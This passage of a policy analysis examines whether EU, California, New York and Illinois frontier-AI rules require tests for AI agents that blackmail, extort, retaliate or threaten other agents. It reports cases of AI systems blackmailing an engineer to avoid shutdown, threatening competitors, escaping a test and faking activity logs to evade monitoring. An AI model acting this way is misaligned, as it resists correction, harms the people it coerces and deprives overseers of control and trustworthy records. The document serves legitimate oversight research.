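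The next step is to consider the nature of each risk. Appendix 1.2.1 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) of the AI Act on high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread. Appendix 1.2.2 adds six that strengthen the case but are not essential, such as harm that is hard to reverse or happens too fast for anyone to stop. Retaliation by leak is very hard to reverse, since nobody can make the employer forget what he has read. Two AI agents could exchange threats and carry them out before either owner noticed.

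### The propensities that bear on coercion

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including capabilities, propensities and features of a model's situation, such as its access to tools. Several of the ten listed propensities are relevant to coercion, and "lawlessness" is probably the most useful.

Under the first part of its definition, a model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. This avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime. A human buyer who threatened to send a newspaper photographs of rats on a supplier's premises unless the supplier cut its price by a fifth would probably be guilty of extortion, so an agent that does the same is acting lawlessly.

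The second part covers a model that acts without reasonable regard to "the legally protected interests of affected persons". This is the Code's best wording for retaliation because it doesn't require a demand and the victim can be anyone. It covers the agent's leak of the customer's messages because the customer has a legally protected interest in his privacy.

Some retaliation is lawful, however. An agent that loses a refund dispute and then posts an accurate but humiliating account of the customer's behavior may not have broken any law. Another item on the list could cover this case, because it refers to a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways and gives manipulation and deception only as examples.

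The wording that most clearly covers threats between AI systems is "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". If Alice's agent threatens to advertise against Bob's shop unless Bob's agent leaves the local market, the two agents are in conflict in any ordinary sense. But the Code doesn't define "conflict", and a Signatory might argue that there is none until the advertisements run. On that reading, an agent whose threats always worked would never be in conflict, because it would never have to carry them out. It makes more sense to read "conflict" as including a readiness to start one, since the list is about what models tend to do.

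The list also mentions "colluding" with other AI systems. Two restaurant chains' buying agents might jointly tell a supplier that they will both release the photographs unless he cuts his prices. Coercion can also produce collusion. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies in order to dictate prices. If the competitor had complied, the two businesses would have been fixing prices together. A test that puts one agent in an office of fictional humans would detect neither kind of collusion.

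Measure 2.1(1) is therefore the Code's best basis for requiring tests for retaliation and for threats between AI systems. It matters less for blackmail by a model trying to avoid shutdown, which the loss-of-control clause already covers.

### Why the duty is weaker than it looks

The Code's glossary defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or with other factors. Worn tyres, for example, are a source of risk, and the risk is a crash. A Signatory does not have to test for a source of risk in its own right. Larkfield has to consider lawlessness when it analyses the risks on its list, but it has no separate duty to measure how lawless its model is.

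The order of the steps makes this worse. A Signatory builds its list from types of harm, and the Code brings in the sources only afterwards. If Larkfield never lists harm to people who cross its agents, it may never ask whether those agents retaliate. Its other tests might still reveal retaliation, because the Code requires open-ended testing for every identified risk. If the loss-of-control tests revealed an agent punishing someone, Larkfield would have to take that into account the next time it compiled the list. It must repeat the process before any significant update, according to CSET.

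The bigger limit is that the Signatory decides which risks it has identified. OpenAI describes a structured process that draws on its own research, outside experts and government agencies, including the European Commission. The process produced the same four categories the Code already names. Extortion appears only as a form of loss of control. OpenAI may have considered other risks and had good reasons to reject them, but its public summary doesn't give those reasons.

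Even a risk the Code names can get little attention. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four named risks, but says its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, is still at an early stage. It thinks monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing before release. A company that takes this view of a risk it must assess is unlikely to volunteer a test for a risk it has no obligation to assess.

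The AI Office can learn something about these choices from the Model Report, which under Measure 7.3 must describe how the Signatory looked for risks beyond the named four. But Larkfield could describe its literature review and workshops without listing every risk it considered and dropped, and the AI Office would then have to ask. Three civil-society groups and their co-signatories complain in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. That capacity would help less here, because a regulator can rerun an evaluation but can only dispute a company's judgement that a risk is not systemic.

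If a Signatory identifies coercion as a systemic risk, it can replace capability tiers with more suitable criteria, which it can't do for loss of control. For instance, Larkfield could decide not to release a model that retaliates in more than one in 10,000 simulated disputes.

### What a notice from the AI Office could do

The AI Office can bring coercion to the attention of a company that would rather ignore it. Under Measure 2.1(1)(a)(iii), a Signatory compiling its list of risks must take account of relevant information that the AI Office has sent it or published. The same applies to information from the Scientific Panel, the AI Act's group of independent experts, and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, which the Code illustrates with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Christoph's *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance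 the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), national institutes now coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan.

If the AI Office published a two-page notice on coercive agents, Larkfield would have to consider it when next compiling its list. The notice would summarise the blackmail experiments, describe the attack on Shambaugh and explain how an agent might threaten or punish people, or other agents, on a large scale.

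Taking the notice into account means weighing it, so Larkfield could still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, in which case no test would follow. A notice that only told companies to run a particular test would probably have less force, because the provision covers "information", not instructions. The AI Office would do better to publish evidence that makes the test hard for companies to refuse.

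Larkfield should see much of this evidence anyway, since it has to review outside research. But after a notice, Larkfield could not claim to have missed it. Every Signatory would also be responding to the same document, so the AI Office could compare their answers and ask why one company had listed retaliation and another had not.

Formal guidance could go further, because Signatories recognise in one of the Code's recitals that the chapter is to be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". If that guidance stated that widespread coercion by agents can be a systemic risk, a Signatory would find it much harder to argue otherwise under the Code. The EU's courts would still have final authority to interpret the Act.

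The experts who led the drafting expected something like this. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called on the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. They also wanted it to set up a foresight unit, because they had found that nobody there was responsible for tracking advances in frontier AI and considering what they meant for the Office's work.

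Channels for giving companies guidance already exist. The European Commission report on risk responsibility, published in October 2026, ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist, and a similar report on Measure 2.1 could use retaliation as an example. The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where it can tell companies how it interprets the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office told Signatories in July that "marginal-risk" clauses were for exceptional circumstances only. These clauses let a company consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe.

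No notice on coercion appears to be on the way. The Scientific Panel met in Brussels on 23 November 2026 to plan its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Conflict between AI systems was not a separate topic, though members could propose others. A week earlier, according to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its work. But under this provision, a Signatory would have to take account of the Forum's views only if the AI Office endorsed the Forum for that purpose.

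### Why researchers worry about threats between AI systems

A notice about threats between AI systems would have to rely much more on theory than one about retaliation, which could point to something close to a real case. An early statement of the problem is Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It draws on research into why wars happen even though fighting is wasteful and both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects who would have won. One explanation is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to exaggerate. Another is that neither can credibly promise to keep to a deal. The agenda considers how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate for such reasons, and how their designers could prevent it.

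*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's survey, covers a wider range of problems. It divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which also appear in the Code's list of propensities. The factors it examines include unequal information and difficulties with commitment and trust. One case study describes AI agents' unprompted attacks on an agent that was overseeing them.

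A threat can be both profitable and wasteful. Suppose the local market is worth $200 to a shop that has it to itself. Alice's agent says it will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's shop unless Bob's agent leaves the market. If the advertisements run, Bob loses $300 of trade, and his customers go to shops in another town.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent makes no threat | $0 | $0 | $0 |
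| Bob's agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 | $0 |
| Bob's agent refuses and the advertisements run | −$100 | −$300 | −$400 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice's agent backs down | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Giving in costs Bob $200. Refusing costs him $300 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff, so his agent should give in only if it estimates a more than two-in-three chance that the advertisements will run.

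If Alice's agent always carries out its threats, Alice profits on average from making them whenever Bob's agent gives in more than one time in three. If Bob's agent gives in half the time, Alice gains $50 on average and Bob loses $250, leaving the two shops $200 poorer overall.

All of that loss comes from carrying out the threat. If Bob's agent gives in, $200 moves from one shop to the other, which is unfair to Bob but destroys nothing. Once Bob's agent has refused, the advertisements cost Alice $100 and win her nothing. An agent that considered only this dispute would back down, and if Bob's agent could predict that, it would always refuse. Alice's agent therefore needs to make its threat believable. If it expects to face other rivals, it may run the advertisements to build a reputation, since making even one of them give up a market worth $200 would more than cover the cost.

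Software may also be able to make commitments that people can't. Alice could publish code that automatically buys the advertisements if Bob's agent refuses. Bob could publish an agent that never gives in, and if Alice's agent saw this in time, it would have no reason to threaten him. But if both owners commit before seeing the other's commitment, the advertisements run and $400 is lost. Both would have been better off if Bob had paid Alice $50 to drop the threat.

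Some later research tries to limit the damage. Oesterheld and colleagues gave agents "surrogate goals". Bob could have his agent treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. Alice's agent could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refused and Alice's agent carried out the threat, Alice would lose $100 and Bob would lose nothing, reducing the total loss from $400 to $100. This works only if Bob's agent responds to both threats in the same way, which testers can check.

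### Whether the worry is too speculative

The numbers in this example are invented. Alice could cap her agent's advertising budget or forbid it to make threats. Bob could complain to a court or a competition authority, and Alice, who is identifiable, would have to answer for what her agent did. The arguments about commitment matter most for systems that, unlike the two shopkeepers' agents, are hard to supervise and have a great deal to bargain over.

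There is little evidence on how often agents threaten one another, and the same is true of other AI risks. The second International AI Safety Report found that data on the frequency and severity of the vast majority of AI harms remain limited, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* reported in February 2026. If a plausible story were enough to put a risk on the list, the list would be far too long, and staff who could be testing for cyberattacks would spend their time on simulated disputes between shops.

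The Code also faces the legal objection that it goes beyond the Act. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a trade group, said this of the final Code and called it overly prescriptive, according to IAPP. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That limit might exclude threat-making, since a fairly simple bargaining program can make a threat. A group of members of the European Parliament, however, thought that the Code narrowed the Act.

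The Code partly addresses the lack of data in a recital that gives particular importance to the precautionary principle where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under the same recital, Signatories should consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading when they identify risks. A company that expects its customers to let their agents negotiate with one another next year therefore can't dismiss threats between agents just because few such negotiations happen now.

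The sceptics are probably right that theory alone should not delay a model's release. But that doesn't let a company leave the subject off its list, because the first steps of Measure 2.1 require only thought and some reading. The sceptics' objection also applies much less to retaliation, where the harm is familiar and an agent has already attacked a real person after a rejection. To find out whether its model makes threats against other AI systems at all, a developer could have two agents play out Alice and Bob's dispute a few hundred times at little cost.

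## California's SB 53 and its extortion clause

The EU's Code mentions neither threats nor extortion, so a test for them depends on broader words such as "lawlessness". California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which it explicitly defines to include a model doing what would be extortion if a human did it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But it applies only to harm on an enormous scale, and it leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

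### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets these conditions, all of which a risk must meet:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
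- The harm is very large: more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack, or what would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

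Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

The oversight condition limits the extortion clause to agents that act largely on their own. If a criminal tells an agent whom to threaten and approves each message, a human is supervising it and the clause doesn't apply. If he gives it a list of companies and lets it decide how to get money from them, the clause probably applies, because nobody oversees the threats. The clause most clearly covers an agent that turns to extortion when its owner asked only for higher profits. A developer in California could not successfully argue that the clause covers only models that help someone else, though a developer in the EU can argue this about the Code's manipulation clause.

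The words "single incident" exclude far more, because losses from separate incidents are not added together. If a million people each lost $2,000 to separate threats, the total would be $2 billion, but no one incident would come near California's threshold. Under the EU's Article 55, many small threats by agents built on one model might add up to a systemic risk.

### Extortion in California's criminal law

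SB 53 doesn't define extortion, so the obvious source for a definition is the state's Penal Code. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 518* defines extortion as obtaining "property or other consideration" from someone, with their consent, through the wrongful use of force or fear. Obtaining an official act from a public officer by the same means also counts. Consent here means only that the victim agrees to hand something over because they are afraid.

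Section 519 lists threats that can create the necessary fear, including a threat to expose a secret. The law firm Shouse Law Group explains that a secret is a fact unknown to the public, or to someone who might want to know it, and so damaging that the victim would probably pay to keep it hidden. An executive's affair or rats in a supplier's warehouse would usually qualify.

It is harder to say whether an agent that demands not to be shut down is asking for property or other consideration. Before 2017, extortion covered only property and official acts. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 500* (2017) shows that legislators then added "consideration", which means anything of value and expressly includes sexual conduct, so the thing obtained need not be money or goods.

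The closest human case is an employee who hears that he is about to be sacked and threatens to reveal his manager's affair unless he keeps his job. If she gives in, he gets wages he would otherwise have lost. An agent gets no wages, but it gets computing time and access to accounts, which the company pays for. A developer could reply that the manager has only changed her mind about a replacement and has handed over nothing of her own. The employee comparison is more convincing, because SB 53 requires us to imagine that a human did the same thing, and because courts must construe the Act liberally. However, this reading of the law is untested.

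Failed threats raise another problem because section 518 requires the offender to obtain something. An engineer who ignores a blackmail email has therefore not suffered completed extortion. California punishes attempts separately, but SB 53's list doesn't mention them. This matters less for a risk assessment than at a trial, because SB 53 concerns what could foreseeably happen, and an agent whose threat fails in a test might succeed with someone more frightened.

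### Trying the four behaviours

When an AI agent blackmails a manager into leaving it running, that is probably extortion, but a developer need not settle the question because the agent is also evading the manager's control. The part of SB 53's definition that covers evading control requires neither a crime nor a lack of oversight, and it includes control by a "user". The manager's loss of control is therefore enough in California if the resulting harm is large enough. Under the EU's Code, a developer could object that she controls only her own company's copy of the model.

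Legislators knew about this behaviour when they passed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, described Anthropic's experiment in which Claude threatened an engineer over his affair to avoid being shut down. The description appears under the heading "Loss of control", which supports treating shutdown blackmail as a way of evading control as well as a form of extortion.

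Extortion for gain easily fits the clause. If a restaurant chain's AI buying agent gets a 20% discount from a supplier by threatening to publish photographs of rats, it has obtained something of value through fear.

Retaliation without a demand isn't extortion, because the agent obtains nothing. It could still fall within the definition if it took another listed form. An agent that hacked into a clinic and wiped its records after losing a dispute would have committed a cyberattack. Forwarding a customer's private messages to his employer probably isn't a cyberattack if the agent already had permission to read them.

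The extortion clause fits threats between AI systems least well. Suppose Alice's agent threatens to advertise against Bob's shop unless Bob's agent leaves the local market. Under SB 53, we imagine a human in place of the agent that makes the threat, but not in place of the agent that receives it. Bob's agent is still software, and it is doubtful that software can give in through "fear" as the Penal Code uses the word. This problem goes away if Bob himself hears of the threat and gives in. Even then, a threat of ordinary advertising is hard to call wrongful, unlike a threat to hack his website.

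### Three hundred hospitals and one engineer

Much depends on the scale of the harm, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a billing company puts an agent in charge of payments for 300 hospitals and asks it to increase revenue. One night, without telling anyone at the company, the agent threatens to lock each hospital's staff out of their patient records unless that hospital pays $4 million by morning.

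If all 300 hospitals pay, they lose $1.2 billion, which is over the threshold. If only 240 pay, they lose $960 million, which is under it. But suppose the agent then locks the records of the other 60, and one patient at each is seriously injured because doctors cannot see what drugs the patient is taking. Sixty serious injuries exceed the limit of 50, so the incident qualifies regardless of how much the hospitals paid.

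This assumes that one night's threats are a single incident, which seems reasonable when one agent sends them all. Suppose instead that 300 agents at 300 billing companies each extort one hospital at different times over a year. The total loss could be the same, and the same tendency in the model could have caused it. But these look like 300 incidents of $4 million each, none of which is catastrophic under the Act.

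The blackmailed engineer's case falls much further below the law's thresholds. If she cancels the replacement and her company spends another $50,000 on an email agent it no longer wants, the loss is 1/20,000 of the property threshold, and nobody has died or been seriously injured.

The result could change if she were responsible for an agent that balances a city's power supply. She plans to retire it because it makes mistakes, but it blackmails her into leaving it running. A month later, one of those mistakes cuts the power, and 60 people are seriously injured. Even if the threat is word for word the same, the agent has now evaded its user's control with catastrophic results. The developer might argue that the blackmail and the power cut were separate incidents, but the agent was running that day only because of the blackmail.

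A developer therefore has to consider where customers will use the model, and can't dismiss a blackmail result just because the fictional victim was one office worker. But a developer that expects customers to use the model only for email can reasonably say that no catastrophe is foreseeable.

### What a developer has to publish

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that sells a model for office email, has trained that model with more than 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year. SB 53 then requires it to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how Larkfield approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and risks from internal use of its models.

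According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Larkfield's framework could describe careful tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, include no test for extortion, and still comply. The law's wording on thresholds also refers to "capabilities", so, like the EU's Code, it encourages companies to measure what a model can do and says little about what the model tends to do.

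If Larkfield says in its framework that it will test every new model for blackmail, however, it can't skip the test to rush a release without risking a penalty. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Larkfield can remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company lawyer may find it safest to promise very little.

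By the time it releases a model, Larkfield must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card. Frontier developers with lower revenue have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

Larkfield must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries could matter for shutdown blackmail, since an agent that works inside Larkfield may have access to the messages of the engineers who decide when to retire it.

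The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkfield's agent had blackmailed people in 45 of 3,000 test runs, Larkfield could not announce that its models never threaten anyone and that extortion therefore posed no catastrophic risk. If Larkfield had never run the test, it could truthfully say that it had not.

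An employee who assesses such risks could report a false statement to the Attorney General, and the law protects that employee from punishment. It doesn't protect outside testers in the same way. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the protection, including hired auditors and people who try to make models misbehave.

The published frameworks add little to the statute's treatment of extortion. OpenAI's framework repeats the crimes in California's definition without naming a test for blackmail, and Anthropic's announcement of its framework doesn't mention blackmail. In a letter supporting the bill, which the committee reproduced, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A law based on existing practice does little to make companies adopt a test that most of them don't already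 run.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state would have very little to verify about coercion unless the company had chosen to look for it.

### Models that deceive or threaten their developers

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

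There are four categories of incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which would include the harm to the 300 hospitals if the losses or injuries passed the threshold.

The remaining category requires no injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, so a company that studies deception does not have to report experiments that produce it.

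This category fits coercion badly because a threat can be honest. Suppose an agent inside Larkfield sincerely threatens to reveal an engineer's affair unless she turns off its monitoring. If she complies, the agent has subverted the company's controls without deceiving anyone. If it had forged a message from her boss to get the same result, Larkfield might have to report it. The category also requires the deception to be against the developer, so it doesn't cover a threat to a manager at one of Larkfield's customers. Legislators could close the first gap by adding "or coercive" after "deceptive".

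The state has also read the incident rules narrowly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from a cybersecurity test, and they also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

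That conclusion is open to question. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring, and a cybersecurity test isn't obviously designed to elicit it. The state could still decide that the attack did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But if an attack by 700 agents wasn't reportable, a private threat to one engineer is unlikely to be.

The public might learn very little even from a reportable case of blackmail. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but Johnson (2025) points out that the report will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

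### Enforcement in the first year

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, and there seems to be no public record of such a lawsuit.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but mainly under laws other than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that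 the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

The case concerns hacking, but the same approach might work for extortion, since neither of those older laws has SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Bonta wants a court order that would, among other things, make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. If a company's agents had extorted money from thousands of Californians, he could ask a court to order coercion tests. The order would come after the harm and bind only that company.

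### Whether a state agency could order the test

No Californian agency appears to have the power to set criteria for a coercion test. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those definitions don't include "catastrophic risk", and the department can only make recommendations.

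Earlier versions of the bill would have given the state somewhat more power. According to the committee's analysis, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Cities can't make up for these changes with their own rules, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

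A newer law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, comes closer. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, it directs the Government Operations Agency to regulate the qualifications, independence and operation of organisations that verify AI systems. These rules govern who may verify a model but don't include the power to require a blackmail test. An earlier version would have created a state commission to develop and publish standards, according to a 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

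Pressure to amend SB 53 grew after the attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would not cover an agent that blackmails someone using an inbox it has permission to read, because the agent bypasses no such controls.

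Newsom's proposals go much further. On 18 November he released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into testing procedures, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. If those standards covered extortion, a developer could no longer decide whether to test for it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

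None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Public accounts of the recommendations focus on emergency shutdowns, escaped agents and AI that designs its own successors, and don't mention threats or extortion.

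## New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, creates an office with power to make rules, so the state may soon have an agency that can tell developers what to test. California has no such agency. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act relies on outside auditors instead. Both the New York and Illinois acts are law, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act are bills, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft.

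The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three have nearly identical definitions. Extortion by an AI agent therefore counts as a catastrophic risk in all three states, but only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

### What changed in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

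The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the protocol had to explain how developers assessed and mitigated risks. The amended Act requires a frontier AI framework instead. A lawyer interviewed for Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thought the two documents were similar, but said the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

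Other changes weakened the Act. The amended version no longer bars developers, as the 2025 version did, from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also defines critical harm more narrowly. The 2025 definition included mass casualties or huge losses that an AI system caused by doing, on its own, almost anything that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The amended definition lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft, along with cyberattacks, help with weapons and evading control.

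New York's Penal Law treats extortion and coercion as different crimes. Extortion is a form of larceny that involves frightening someone into handing over property. Coercion is frightening someone into doing something they have a right not to do, for instance by threatening to expose a secret. An agent that blackmails its manager into cancelling a shutdown fits the definition of coercion much better, because the manager hands over no property. The 2025 version would have covered both crimes, but the amended list names only extortion.

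Shutdown blackmail still falls within the amended definition as a way of evading control. But suppose a construction company's AI agent blackmails a safety inspector into approving a faulty dam, which later fails and kills 60 people. The company can still switch the agent off, and the agent obtained an approval rather than property. Obtaining an official act through fear is extortion in California but coercion in New York, so the same words in the two states' AI laws could lead to different results. A New York court might avoid this by giving "extortion" its Californian meaning, since the state's legislators copied the definition from California.

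The amendments also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. The 2025 list, which the National Law Review summarises, included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. That would arguably have covered an agent frightening one of its developer's engineers into switching off its monitoring. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the amended Act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's subversion of its developer's monitoring only if the model used deception. New York therefore has the same gap as California for threats that involve no deception, although its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

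### What the New York office could require

The new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. According to IRMI, the office may adopt regulations as needed to implement the Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. But a rule that implements a provision has to be connected to something the Act already requires, and the Act doesn't require any particular test.

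The office might write any of three rules for Larkfield, the invented company that sells a model for office email. The mildest would be a reporting form with a separate heading for each kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. Under "extortion", Larkfield would have to describe its tests or state that it had none and explain why. The office could very probably require this, because Larkfield must already publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and would only have to say which parts of the definition those assessments covered.

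Under a stronger rule, a framework would be incomplete unless it included a way to find out whether a model commits extortion. The office could argue that the framework is supposed to manage catastrophic risk, that the definition of catastrophic risk includes extortion, and that Larkfield can't manage a risk it never looks for. Larkfield would reply that the Act calls for Larkfield's own approach, and that it had judged catastrophic extortion by an email agent too unlikely to need a test. The office has a reasonable case but could lose.

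The office's legal authority would be weakest if it ordered a specific experiment, such as 500 runs in each of six fictional workplaces. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had decided a policy question that legislators had debated and failed to resolve. A court could reach the same conclusion about a compulsory blackmail test, because legislators and the governor argued for so long over what to require of developers.

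DFS has ordered specific tests before. Its cybersecurity rules make banks and insurers carry out yearly penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into their systems. But those rules rest on the department's wide powers over financial companies, and its powers over AI developers come from a much narrower Act. A developer could cite Hochul's complaint about specificity to argue that the amendments were meant to limit its obligations, while the office could argue that detailed rules supply the precision she wanted.

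Even the reporting form could have some effect. Larkfield could truthfully write "none" under "extortion", but that entry would be public and appear alongside those of competitors that had run the test. Larkfield would probably not prepare a separate document for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have together created a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

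The office must first handle filings from large developers. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement with DFS about their ownership and contacts, and they must pay a share of the cost of administering the filings. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will also enforce some of the Act's provisions and can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of New York's.

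### Whether an Illinois auditor could insist on a test

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duties to publish a framework and have it audited don't begin until 1 January 2028.

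Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to test every new model for autonomous extortion. If an auditor asks for the results and finds that nobody ran the tests, the auditor should report that Larkfield has broken its promise. The auditor could reach the same conclusion if Larkfield had made a vaguer promise, such as assessing "all forms of catastrophic risk", and had no evidence about extortion.

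If the framework mentions only biological weapons and cyberattacks, the auditor has much less basis for objecting. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it had to do, and Larkfield would have done everything it promised. The auditor might argue that the framework itself breaks the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes these frameworks as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and one that omits extortion leaves out part of the definition of that risk. But Larkfield could answer that the law lets it decide how to manage each risk, and it could hire a different auditor the following year.

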